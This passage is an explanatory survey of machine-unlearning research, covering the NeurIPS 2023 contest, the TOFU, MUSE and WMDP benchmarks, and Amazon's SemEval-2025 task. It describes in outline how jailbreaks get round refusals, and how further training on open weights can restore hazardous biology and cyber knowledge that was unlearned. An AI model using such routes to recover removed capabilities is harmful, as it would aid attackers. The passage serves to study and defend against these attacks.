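If F is 0.10, and the unlearned models reach 95% accuracy on the retain set and 92% on the test set, compared with 99% and 96% for the retrained models, the final score is 0.10 × 0.960 × 0.958 = 0.092. Losing about four percentage points of accuracy on each set therefore lowers the score by 8%. Speed matters only for meeting the time limit, so a method that takes five seconds has no advantage over one that takes fifty.

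A method that matched retraining perfectly would score about 1, but the fifth-place team scored 0.0785. If all its forget-set images had earned about the same number of points, this would correspond to an ε of roughly 2 for each image, meaning that some test would give a particular verdict about seven times as often for one kind of model (unlearned or retrained) as for the other. The points were probably spread unevenly, but the entries near the top clearly still fell well short of matching retraining.

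### What the best teams did

The eight leading methods all damaged the network so that it lost what it had learned, then trained it briefly to recover its accuracy. The table leaves out technical details. The "filters" in the table are the weights an image network uses to detect shapes and textures.

| Place and team | How the method erases | How it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. fanchuan | Trains the model to give every age group the same probability for forget pictures, then pushes its outputs for forget and retain pictures apart | Trains on the retain set after each round of pushing |
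| 2. Kookmin University team | Resets 30% of the filter weights, choosing those on which forget and retain pictures have the most similar effect | Trains on the retain set, changing the surviving filter weights only a tenth as fast |
| 3. Seif Eddine Achour | Adds random noise to all the filters | Trains on the retain set with most emphasis on the commonest age group |
| 4. Sebastian Oleszko | Resets 99% of the weights, keeping only the largest | Trains on the retain set while keeping the model about as certain as the original |
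| 5. toshi_k and marvelworld | In about half the runs, swaps the rows and columns of every filter | Trains again; in the other runs, trains on invented labels that imitate a retrained model's mistakes |
| 6. Algorithmic Amnesiacs | Resets the first and last layers | Copies the original model's answers on separate pictures, then trains on the retain set |
| 7. Jiaxi Sun | Resets the last layer and adds noise to nine layers chosen at random | Trains on the retain set |
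| 8. Forget | Resets randomly chosen layers, several times over | Copies the original model's answers on the retain set after each reset |

At least four of these methods, those in third, fourth, sixth and seventh place, did not use the forget set at all. They damaged what the network had learned indiscriminately, then trained on the retain set to restore what should stay. This is in effect a shortened retraining that starts from what is left of the old network. Oleszko's version, which discarded 99% of the weights, needed about three passes through the retain set, compared with 30 for the original training. The approach works when the developer still has all the retained data and can go through it several times in under a minute, which is realistic for 24,000 photographs but not for the text used to train a large language model.

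The fifth-placed team combined two unrelated methods, using one in 246 of its 512 runs and the other in 266. This is a legitimate random procedure because unlearning is defined over the whole range of possible results. A mixture of two methods probably also covers more of the range of retrained models than either one alone. But the person who asked for deletion would receive only one of the results. The organizers could not reproduce this entry and left it out of their later analysis.

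### Comparison with earlier methods, and cheaper tests

For the findings paper, the organizers compared the other seven leading methods with five from the research literature and with their own baseline. Several of the seven beat all the earlier methods on forgetting quality and on the final score. Oleszko's method had the best forgetting quality, but it lost the most from its final score because of reduced accuracy, which is unsurprising given that it discards 99% of the weights.

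The comparison is biased toward the contest entries, because the teams had spent weeks improving the score it used, while the earlier methods had other aims. The organizers acknowledged this and tried to compensate by testing a range of settings for each earlier method, generally 27 combinations run ten times each, and keeping the combination with the best final score. Few users of unlearning could run such a search. Four of the paper's fifteen authors had developed SCRUB, one of the defeated methods, so they had no evident reason to favour the contest entries. The result is good evidence of progress on this score, but weaker evidence of progress in unlearning generally.

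They also compared the score with a simpler and more common measure, the accuracy gap, which is the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. The baseline correctly classified about 93.6% of the forget pictures and the retrained models about 85.6%, a gap of eight points. Several methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting quality. Models with the same average accuracy can make mistakes on different pictures, so papers that report only this gap may overstate how much their methods forget.

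The organizers also tested whether the methods work on other data. They used FEMNIST, a collection of digits and letters handwritten by many people, and reduced it to the size of the face dataset. The forget set contained 467 images from writers who supposedly wanted their data deleted. The organizers first applied each method with the settings from the face contest, then tried a few nearby settings.

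On FEMNIST, only some of the contest methods still beat the earlier ones. Oleszko's was by far the best without any adjustment, perhaps because it is so simple. The organizers found no good settings for the winning method, fanchuan, among those they tried. They had to drop a rule from Achour's method because it was written for ten age groups and FEMNIST has 62 kinds of character. Random Label, an older method that trains the model on random labels for the forget set and then on the retain set, did better than several of the leading contest entries. The organizers noted that more careful adjustment could change this order, but a company with a deletion request would want a method that doesn't need it.

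The organizers also used these tests to find out how much accuracy they had given up by scoring cheaply. The most reliable version repeats the whole measurement 20 times with newly trained models each time. In the findings paper they used 1,024 models of each kind per measurement, so they needed about 41,000 trained networks in all. They compared this with three cheaper versions:

| Version | Original models trained | Retrained models | What it lost |
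|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20,480 | 20,480 | Reference version |
| Resampling from a fixed pool | 8,192 | 8,192 | Little; smaller pools gave worse estimates |
| Reusing one set of models | 1,024 | 1,024 | Little; similar scores and the same order of methods |
| Reusing retrained models, one original | 1 | 1,024 | Underestimated fanchuan |

The contest used the design that required the least computation, with 512 retrained models instead of 1,024 and a single measurement. It was the only design that gave misleading results for a leading method, the winning entry fanchuan. The organizers attribute this to fanchuan adding no deliberate randomness. Its unlearned models all start from one original network and follow nearly the same path, so they end up similar to each other, while retrained models vary more widely. Methods that add noise or reset random weights avoid this problem, so the design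 may have favoured them, and contestants could not have known this.

Using the same models to choose the best rule and to measure its errors could distort the score, because a rule may fit one sample by chance. The organizers repeated the analysis with a separate set of models for each step. The forgetting scores rose slightly, and the order of the methods stayed the same.

### Objections, and the organizers' replies

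All the contest results came from one kind of network, one training procedure and one dataset of faces. The forget set was unusual because it contained only two of the ten age groups, and nearly all its pictures came from the most common one. The organizers had warned in August 2023 that the results might not apply elsewhere, and they added the FEMNIST experiment partly to test this. They said they stopped at two datasets because their method required so much computation, and they asked others to try different forget sets and networks.

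The contest included no language model. Pedregosa began his talk with language models that can be prompted to reproduce people's email and work addresses, yet the contest's model could give only ten different answers. The organizers have not replied to this directly, but they wrote that they did not claim their definition or score suited every use of unlearning, and they hoped others would develop separate measures for separate problems. Their scoring could not simply be applied to language models, because it requires retraining the model hundreds of times, which nobody can afford for a large one. Amazon later ran a contest for language models, *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), with a different scoring method.

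The competition also did not test whether an attacker could recover the deleted data. The scoring rules used only a model's confidence in its answers. The organizers did not inspect the weights, try to reconstruct faces, or briefly train the unlearned models further to see whether the forgotten information returned. They replied that comparing millions of weights directly is too hard, and cited research in which access to the weights did not always improve membership inference. They also designed their code so that others can add stronger attacks. Their reply is reasonable for membership inference, but it leaves open whether further training would bring back the forgotten faces.

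Averaging over the forget set can hide pictures that were forgotten poorly. The right to erasure belongs to each person, who gains little from knowing that the company forgot other people's pictures well. The organizers considered scoring each method by its worst picture, but decided against it because many methods were equally bad in the worst case, so the score would hardly have distinguished them. Their later analysis found that some pictures were poorly forgotten, with a high ε, under all twelve methods examined. Methods also failed on different pictures. The hardest pictures for the two methods with the best forgetting quality, Oleszko's and Forget, were largely different.

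Perhaps the most serious objection is the amount of computation that checking requires. Approximate unlearning is meant to avoid retraining a model once, but the contest's test of whether it worked required retraining 512 times. The organizers agreed that repeating the test for every deletion would defeat the purpose, but suggested that a developer might test a method thoroughly once and then trust it for later requests. That would be reasonable only if the method performs about equally well across forget sets and datasets, and the FEMNIST results give little reason to expect this of several of the best entries.

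Achour, who came third, argued in his part of the slides that the retrained model is not always the ideal, so similarity to it is a poor measure of unlearning. In their paper, the organizers accept this point for some purposes. A developer who wants to remove the effects of wrong labels or poisoned data cares about whether the bad behaviour has gone, and other researchers have proposed measures for that. But the organizers kept retraining as the standard for deletion requests.

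### What the contest changed

The challenge's most concrete result was reusable code. The organizers published the scoring program in May 2024, and leading teams explained their methods on Kaggle. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark of unlearning methods for image classification, tested methods from teams in the top seven places, drawing on their write-ups.

A review in *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) illustrates the need for published code. It covered 49 papers on unlearning for image classification that appeared at leading security, machine-learning and computer-vision venues between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 28 (57.1%) came with code, 15 (30.6%) reported experiments without sharing code, and 6 (12.2%) were purely theoretical. Only 12 papers, fewer than a quarter of the total, included both code and full instructions for running it.

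Li and colleagues credit the contest with promoting the availability of code in the unlearning community. They did not measure this effect, since they give one figure for all six years and do not compare papers from before and after the contest. Their claim is still plausible because the contest made several working methods and a scoring program public within a few months.

Li and colleagues tested 23 methods, including competition winners, in six situations. The model had to forget random pictures from one category, random pictures from all categories, a whole category, the pictures on which it had made the smallest errors, those on which it had made the largest errors, or pictures that an attacker had poisoned. No method was consistently effective. The researchers kept the settings from each method's original paper, which probably hurt methods that their inventors had adjusted to the hidden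 face data. But the organizers had found the same weakness on FEMNIST, so two groups with different tests agree that a high place in the contest does not guarantee good results elsewhere.

The contest's influence on how researchers evaluate unlearning is harder to judge, because its central idea, comparing many unlearned models with many retrained ones image by image, resembles stronger forms of membership inference that other unlearning researchers were adopting at about the same time. Work on testing still refers to the findings paper. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites it, along with several works on unlearning in language models, where retraining hundreds of times is not feasible.

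The organizers' stated reasons for studying unlearning broadened slightly. In June 2023 they wrote mainly about user privacy. A year later, the findings paper opened with legal, privacy and safety problems, although all its experiments still concerned deletion requests from users. In the appendix, the organizers also warned that someone could use unlearning to remove a language model's defences, for example by making it forget the examples that had taught it to avoid toxic text. The contest had not addressed this danger.

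## Three language-model benchmarks and who paid for them: TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

The scoring method of the NeurIPS contest took too much computation to use on large language models. In 2024, three groups published benchmarks that took less. A benchmark is a fixed set of data with a fixed way of scoring, so that researchers can compare their methods. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), published in January, tests whether models can forget fictional people. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) followed in March and covers hazardous knowledge. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), published in July, uses news articles and the Harry Potter novels. TOFU and MUSE concern privacy and copyright, while WMDP concerns safety.

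| | TOFU | MUSE | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main institutions | Carnegie Mellon University | University of Washington, Princeton University, University of Southern California, University of Chicago, Google Research | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI, University of California, Berkeley, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), SecureBio |
| Funders | Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence; DARPA, a US military research agency | None named | Manifund, for the dataset; a Vitalik Buterin fellowship and the MATS programme, for three authors |
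| Stated purpose | Protecting private individuals under the right to be forgotten | Meeting deletion requests made on privacy or copyright grounds | Preventing malicious use of AI |
| What the model should forget | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | BBC news articles, or the Harry Potter novels | Hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity |
| Measure of success | A statistical test cannot tell the model from one that never saw those authors, and it still answers other questions well | Six criteria, three for data owners and three for companies that run models | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions falls to about 25%, the guessing rate, while general knowledge stays the same |

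### Microsoft's attempt to forget Harry Potter

In October 2023, before any of the three benchmarks appeared, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft published *Who's Harry Potter?*, in which they tried to make a language model forget J. K. Rowling's copyrighted novels. They reported that the model became much less familiar with the books when answering questions and completing passages.

As Lee and colleagues describe the method, the developer trains a copy of the model further on the novels, so that the copy becomes even more inclined to write about Harry Potter. Comparing the two models reveals which words the novels make more likely. The developer then shifts the original model's probabilities in the opposite direction:

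p_new = p_old − α(p_copy − p_old).

Suppose the original gives "Ron" a probability of 60% as the next word after "Harry's best friend is", and the copy gives it 80%. If α is 2, the new probability is 60 − 2 × 20 = 20%. Lee and colleagues applied this correction as the model wrote, without changing its weights, so their version suppresses the novels but does not remove them.

MUSE scored how closely a model could continue passages from the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model trained on the novels scored 99.8, and one that had never seen them scored 14.3. Microsoft's method lowered the trained model's score to 18.0, so it had nearly stopped reciting them. But it still scored 55.7 on questions about the story, compared with 59.4 before unlearning and 28.9 for the model that had never seen the novels.

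Maini and colleagues also objected that famous people and characters appear in so many documents that it is unclear what forgetting them would mean, and that they need privacy less than ordinary people do. This was one reason they designed TOFU around obscure people.

### TOFU: invented authors

TOFU stands for "Task of Fictitious Unlearning". Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and wants a chatbot to stop answering questions about them. Nobody could be sure which of the trillions of words in the training data were relevant to a real person. The researchers therefore invented people and taught a model about them, so that they knew exactly what it had to forget.

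The TOFU researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 in all. In a trial with 50 authors, the results were repetitive: most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, very often in August, and their book titles repeatedly included words such as "shadows", "whispers" and "tides". For the final version, the researchers chose each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

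They then trained two fairly small models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Microsoft's Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 answers. An unlearning method must make the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and its computation may grow only in proportion to the number of examples it has to forget.

To measure forgetting, they compare how probable the model finds wrong and right answers. For each question the truth ratio is

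R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of the right answer, reworded),

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. One question asks in which genre Carmen Montenegro writes, and the right answer is historical fiction. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and the wrong ones 0.10 on average. The ratio is then 0.25, which suggests that it knows the answer. A model that has never heard of Montenegro might give both 0.20, a ratio of 1. Rewording the right answer guards against methods that make the model avoid only the exact sentence it learned.

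Maini and colleagues calculate this ratio for every question in the forget set, both for the unlearned model and for a model trained only on the retain set. They compare the two sets of ratios with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test's p-value, which they call forget quality, is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two models behaved alike. A value below the usual threshold of 0.05 is evidence that the unlearned model still shows the effects of training on the forget set.

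The threshold is easier to reach for smaller forget sets. With n ratios from each model, the test detects a difference when the gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.30 for two authors (40 questions) and 0.10 for twenty authors (400 questions). An unlearned model with a gap of 0.2 would therefore pass the two-author task and fail the twenty-author one, although it is equally far from the model trained on the retain set in both. Scores on tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

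The other half of the score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements of how well the model still answers questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. A single low measurement sharply reduces the harmonic mean. If eight measurements are 0.9 and one is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80 but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

All four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried failed. On the two-author task, none reached a forget quality of 0.05. Some did on the larger tasks, but only by ruining the model. When asked about a writer's plans, one unlearned model started a sentence and then repeated the word "running". Nonsense can score well on forget quality because a ruined model assigns similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so a method needs a good score on both halves of the evaluation. In one experiment with ten authors, the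 model lost most of its accuracy on the other invented authors, less on real authors and almost none on general facts.

Other researchers soon reported better results. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (June 2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author task, where 1 is perfect. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) called TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language-model unlearning. Maini and colleagues acknowledged a limitation of the benchmark. Their models learn about the fictional authors in a short final stage of training, whereas a real person's data is mixed into the much larger body of text used at the start. Success on TOFU is therefore only weak evidence that a company could honour a real deletion request.

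The Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, part of a German engineering company, supported two of TOFU's five authors. DARPA supported a third through GARD, a programme on defending AI systems against attempts to deceive them. Neither provided funding specifically for privacy, so the funding does not explain TOFU's subject.

### MUSE: data owners and deployers

Lee and colleagues thought TOFU was too small and artificial. Its largest forget set has about 150,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), and the benchmark tests only questions and answers. They cited the GDPR and two copyright lawsuits, against GitHub and OpenAI, as reasons for a more realistic test. Their news collection consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, with a forget set of 800,000 tokens. Their other collection has the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and articles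 from a fan encyclopedia as the retain set, since a developer might have to delete the novels but would want the model to still discuss them.

MUSE ("Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation") has three criteria for the people who own the data:

1. **No verbatim memorization.** When the model receives the beginning of a passage, it should not continue it word for word.
2. **No knowledge memorization.** It should not be able to answer questions about the text.
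3. **No privacy leakage.** Membership inference should not show that the text was in the training data. If hospital records trained a model to diagnose one disease, merely learning that someone's record was among them reveals the illness.

The other three are for the deployer, the company that runs the model:

4. **Utility.** The model should still know what is in the retain set.
5. **Scalability.** The method should still work when the forget set is large.
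6. **Sustainability.** It should still work after several requests in a row. Lee and colleagues point out that companies can't simply wait and combine requests, because someone who asks for deletion a month after someone else is also entitled to a prompt response.

For privacy leakage, Lee and colleagues estimate the chance, called the AUC, that the model finds a random forgotten article more surprising than a random article it never saw. The score is

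(AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

For the news articles, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, close to chance. A model trained on the articles has an AUC of almost 0 because it predicts familiar text well, and its score is about −100%. An unlearning method that goes too far may raise the AUC to 0.98, for a score of about +108%. Both extremes reveal that the model was trained on the articles, so a good score is near zero.

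Lee and colleagues tested eight methods. The table gives their results for four of these on the news articles, along with scores for the original and retrained models. All scores except privacy leakage run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Continues forgotten articles | Answers questions about them | Privacy leakage | Answers questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on everything | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
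| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent: trains the model to get forgotten text wrong | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| The same, with ordinary training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler form of gradient ascent, with a penalty for changed answers on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |
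| Task vector: trains a copy further on the forget set, then subtracts the change in weights | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |

The retrained model does not score zero, because it can guess some answers and phrases. Gradient ascent comes closest to the privacy standard, but only because it leaves the model unable to answer anything. The task vector method keeps the model useful but removes almost nothing. Every method between these extremes reduces utility and still fails on privacy. Utility also fell as Lee and colleagues enlarged the forget set to 3.3 million tokens and as they processed four unlearning requests in turn. They concluded that existing methods were not ready for real use.

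Lee and colleagues thank the reviewers of GenLaw, a workshop on generative AI and law, but name no funder. Nine of the ten authors listed only university affiliations. The tenth, Chiyuan Zhang, worked at Google Research, so Google paid for at least some of his time.

### WMDP: hazardous knowledge

WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". The researchers who built it wanted to make models less useful to people planning biological, chemical or cyber attacks, not to fulfil requests to delete data. The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can sometimes get round the refusals with carefully written prompts called jailbreaks. A model that lacks the knowledge could not reveal it even when jailbroken. In March 2024, TIME's *Researchers Develop New Technique to Wipe Dangerous Knowledge From AI Systems* described the work and contrasted it with earlier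 papers on copyright and the right to be forgotten, including Microsoft's.

WMDP consists of four-option multiple-choice questions. Publishing questions about the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the researchers asked about knowledge that is close to those facts, comes before them or forms one part of them. At least two experts from different organizations reviewed each question. The researchers removed questions that experts considered too sensitive, and lawyers checked the rest against US export rules. The first version had 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. In April 2024 the team corrected formatting errors and dropped some of the cybersecurity questions, according to project notes copied by Ecosyste.ms. The conference version, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), has 3,668 questions.

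The researchers also checked whether the public questions were a fair substitute by comparing them with 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the method affected more than the published questions, though both sets came from the same experts.

### The Manifund grant

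Of the three benchmarks, only WMDP has a public record of what somebody paid for it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was one of the people who chose projects in the regranting programme of Manifund, a website where donors fund projects and discuss them openly.

The proposal named Alexander Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nathaniel Li, an undergraduate there, as research leads. They planned to build datasets of hazardous knowledge, develop methods for removing it and pass the results to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The money was to pay consultants and contractors to write the questions. The partners included cybersecurity researchers at Carnegie Mellon and biosecurity experts at MIT, notably in Kevin Esvelt's laboratory. The proposal also covered radiological and nuclear knowledge, but the finished benchmark does not.

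The researchers asked for $280,000, their estimate of the full cost of the dataset, and Hendrycks reviewed and approved the budget. Rachel Weinberg of Manifund then cut the grant to $190,000, which was all that remained in the pot for regrantors, and apologized for raising false expectations. The size of the grant is therefore weak evidence of how Manifund rated the project.

Hendrycks gave his reasons on the same page. He thought that removing hazardous abilities from models would greatly reduce the existential risk from malicious use, and that Pan had a strong record. He also thought research had an unusually good chance of influencing regulation, because the White House had just issued an executive order instructing NIST to help develop standards for powerful models with both civilian and military uses. His main reservation was that the project had many parts and little time. President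 Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 and the benchmark appeared in March 2024, so the grant was made between those dates.

Under "conflicts of interest", Hendrycks wrote that he would help advise the project. He is also one of the paper's two senior authors, with Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, and 15 of its more than fifty authors gave the Center for AI Safety as an affiliation. So the same person chose the project, approved its budget, supervised the work and led the organization that ran it. He disclosed the conflict, and Weinberg made the final decision, but her only stated reason was that the research fell within Manifund's scope. In a small field, the people best able to judge a proposal often know the applicants. The arrangement was quick and transparent, but nobody independent assessed the proposal in public.

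Li and colleagues put the cost of developing the questions at over $200,000, so at least $10,000 came from sources other than the grant, and probably much more if one counts salaries and computing. *The WMDP Benchmark* describes how the Center for AI Safety brought the experts together in collaboration with Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and employed eleven of the paper's authors. Neither organization has published what it spent on the project. The Center also had general support from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. Pan held a Vitalik Buterin fellowship for research on existential risks from AI, and MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers, supported two other authors.

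The plan to influence NIST depended on an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The benchmark already had users outside government by then, so the revocation mattered less to its success than Hendrycks's comments might suggest.

### WMDP's result in 2024, and how it has held up

Li and colleagues developed an unlearning method called CUT, which they later revised and renamed RMU. The forget set contained research papers related to the biosecurity questions and GitHub documents related to cybersecurity. They did not use the test questions for unlearning, because they wanted the method to remove a model's knowledge of a whole subject using a limited sample of texts. There is no retrained model to compare the unlearned model with.

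A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its internal signals, before it produces an answer. CUT changes these signals in three steps:

1. It tells the model that it is an expert in a subject such as penetration testing, then that it is a novice, and records the signals each time. The difference, h, points from expert to novice.
2. It trains the model so that hazardous texts x produce signals shifted in the direction h.
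3. At the same time, it trains the model to keep its old signals on harmless texts y from Wikipedia.

The training minimizes

‖M_new(x) − (M_old(x) + c·h)‖² + α‖M_new(y) − M_old(y)‖²,

where M_old and M_new are the signals before and after unlearning, c sets how far to push, and α sets how much weight to give to the harmless texts. A larger α protects general knowledge but makes forgetting harder.

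The researchers tried this on two models whose weights anyone could download. General knowledge here means accuracy on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The figures, from the first version of the paper, are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
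| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Zephyr's scores on the hazardous questions fell almost to the guessing rate, while its general-knowledge score fell 1.5 points and Yi's fell 3.9. SCRUB, which the NeurIPS organizers had also tested, only reduced Zephyr's biosecurity score to 45.2% and lowered its general-knowledge score by 4.8 points. The general-knowledge score is an average, and accuracy fell sharply on the MMLU questions closest to the forgotten subjects, introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the unlearning because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. They suggested that developers could give the unlearned model to the public and the full model to approved researchers.

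The WMDP researchers also tried to recover the unlearned knowledge. An automated jailbreak that broke the original Yi in fewer than 50 steps still produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing, but they ran this test on only one question from each subject. They also trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned model's internal signals, and these did little better than guessing. They acknowledge that the method does not stop someone with an open model's weights from teaching it the subject again.

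The experiments that Bogen and colleagues cite have shown this last weakness to be the most serious. The 2024 result is therefore sound as a finding about test scores, but not as evidence that the knowledge was gone. Li and colleagues' claim that the knowledge was unrecoverable was too strong for attackers with access to the weights.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that a new method, UUE, scores lower than RMU on hazardous knowledge and slightly higher on general knowledge. The tests used Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, both from 2023 and far smaller than today's leading models, so the results are weak evidence about what unlearning would do to a current model.

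Other researchers have tried to reach the same goal without unlearning. Li and colleagues mentioned leaving hazardous texts out of the training data, but noted that users could restore the knowledge by further training. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* describes work with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, in which models trained on filtered data resisted later attempts to do this. If that result is reliable, filtering is better for developers who plan to publish their weights, but it doesn't help with existing models. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) add in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that even successful changes to a model may not be enough, because many AI systems can also search documents or store memories that still contain the information.

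### Do the authors' backgrounds predict the purpose?

Roughly speaking, privacy researchers led TOFU and MUSE, and AI-safety researchers led WMDP. Pratyush Maini, the lead author of TOFU, had earlier worked on detecting whether a model was trained on someone else's data, with Nicolas Papernot, who led the group behind SISA. Four MUSE authors, including Weijia Shi and Yangsibo Huang, had written a 2023 paper on working out which texts a language model had trained on. TOFU cites that paper as evidence that Microsoft's model retained knowledge of Harry Potter, and MUSE uses its test to measure privacy leakage. Of the WMDP researchers, Hendrycks had published a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021, and Pan had studied AI agents that pursue the wrong goals.

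The account works less well for the other authors:

- **Zico Kolter**, a senior author of TOFU, wrote a 2023 paper on jailbreaks with Andy Zou and Zifan Wang, both later authors of WMDP.
- **Ariel Herbert-Voss**, an author of WMDP, had helped to write a 2021 study that extracted personal information and other training data from a language model. TOFU and MUSE both cite it to explain why privacy matters.
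- **Shashwat Goel and Ponnurangam Kumaraguru** worked on unlearning before they joined WMDP. They had studied how to test whether a classifier has really forgotten data, and how to remove the effects of corrupted data.

Maini and colleagues also considered safety in the TOFU paper. They wrote that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, could be treated as a kind of unlearning, but they left it out because it was already a large field. Kolter could have worked on either privacy or safety, and TOFU was about privacy. The organization that started a project is therefore a better guide to its purpose than its authors' earlier papers, at least in these three cases. The Center for AI Safety convened WMDP and the Center's director chose it for funding, so safety was its purpose before most of the authors had joined.

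The older purposes of unlearning remained after WMDP. Li and colleagues presented their work as an extension of research that had started with privacy law. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) listed privacy, copyright and safety as the three main reasons for unlearning, and gave WMDP as the example for safety.

### OpenUnlearning: one code base for all three

At first, each benchmark had its own program, data format and measures. Researchers had to adapt a new method separately for each one, and small differences in the adaptations could change the results. In 2025 Vineeth Dorna, Anmol Mekala and colleagues, mostly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Carnegie Mellon, released *OpenUnlearning*, a free code library that runs TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. Three of its seven authors, Maini, Kolter and Zachary Lipton, had co-written TOFU, and the library replaced the original TOFU code.

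It separates the model, the data, the unlearning method and the tests into interchangeable parts. A researcher writes a method once, then selects a benchmark in a settings file. The group included 13 existing methods and 16 measures, and published more than 450 unlearned models so others could study them without repeating the computation.

They also used the library to test the measures themselves. A good measure should distinguish a model that has the knowledge from one that never had it, and should still do so after someone has trained the model a little further or rounded its weights. The second requirement addresses the main weakness of WMDP's original evaluation, since a low score on the questions is of limited value if an hour of further training reverses it.

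A common code base doesn't make the scores equivalent. A high forget quality on TOFU means that a model resembles one that never saw certain authors, while 26% on WMDP means only that the model fails certain questions. A method can therefore do well on one and badly on the other. Not everyone adopted the same tests, either. Amazon's researchers built a separate benchmark, LUME, for their own contest. But OpenUnlearning did bring the two purposes together in everyday research. It cites data privacy, model safety and regulatory compliance as joint reasons for unlearning, and a researcher using the library to work on deletion requests can test the same method on hazardous knowledge by changing a few settings.

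## SemEval-2025 Task 4: Amazon's unlearning competition for language models

In 2024 a group led by Amazon set up an unlearning competition as Task 4 of SemEval-2025, part of a yearly series of shared tasks on language processing. Teams had to make a language model forget invented stories, the personal details of invented people, and real biographies from Wikipedia. The organizers ran each team's code on data the team had never seen. This made it harder to keep adjusting a method until its scores improved, which researchers can do with TOFU, MUSE or WMDP because they run those tests themselves on data they can see. A Greek university team won clearly, but the organizers concluded that unlearning remained an unsolved problem.

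### Organizers, prizes and turnout

Nine people wrote the organizers' overview, *SemEval-2025 Task 4*. Seven worked at Amazon AGI, the company's division for general-purpose AI. Three of the seven also had university posts: Kai-Wei Chang at UCLA, Volkan Cevher at EPFL in Lausanne and Mingyi Hong at the University of Minnesota, who later received a grant for unlearning research. The other two were Yixin Wan of UCLA and Xiaomeng Jin of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). By comparison, Google employed half of the organizers of the 2023 contest.

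SemEval (2024) announced the task on 17 July 2024, and the organizers released the data and the main model on 2 September. In November they added a smaller model and promised the three best teams prizes of $1,000, $750 and $500, a total of $2,250. Teams submitted their code by mid-January 2025. The organizers tested it that month, published the results in early February and held the closing workshop in Vienna on 31 July and 1 August. They did not say who paid for the prizes, but they ran all the tests on Amazon's cloud service.

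The organizers reported over 100 submissions from over 30 institutions. Each submission was one file of code, and each team could send up to five, of which the best counted. In early January the organizers had planned to accept only one per team because they lacked computing power. Their overview counts 24 teams with nearly 70 members, which works out at four or five files per team, and some teams had members at several institutions. The contest's website gives 26 teams, and the organizers have not explained the difference. ZJUKLAB, a team from Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, took second place and described itself as second among 26. The organizers ranked only 14 teams on the main model and listed another six as excluded, so ZJUKLAB was second of 14 on the list that decided the prizes.

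The 2023 contest attracted more than 1,100 teams. Equipment probably explains part of the difference, since a language model with 7 billion weights needs far more powerful hardware than a small image classifier. Several teams told the organizers they had no machine with more than one graphics processor.

### The data, the models and the one-hour limit

The organizers built three collections of short texts and divided each almost equally between the forget set and the retain set.

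| Subtask | Texts | Forget set | Retain set | Real-world case it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented stories of 150 to 200 words | 199 | 194 | Copyrighted writing |
| 2 | Invented biographies with personal details | 203 | 202 | Private information |
| 3 | Real biographies from Wikipedia | 295 | 294 | Real documents from the model's training data |

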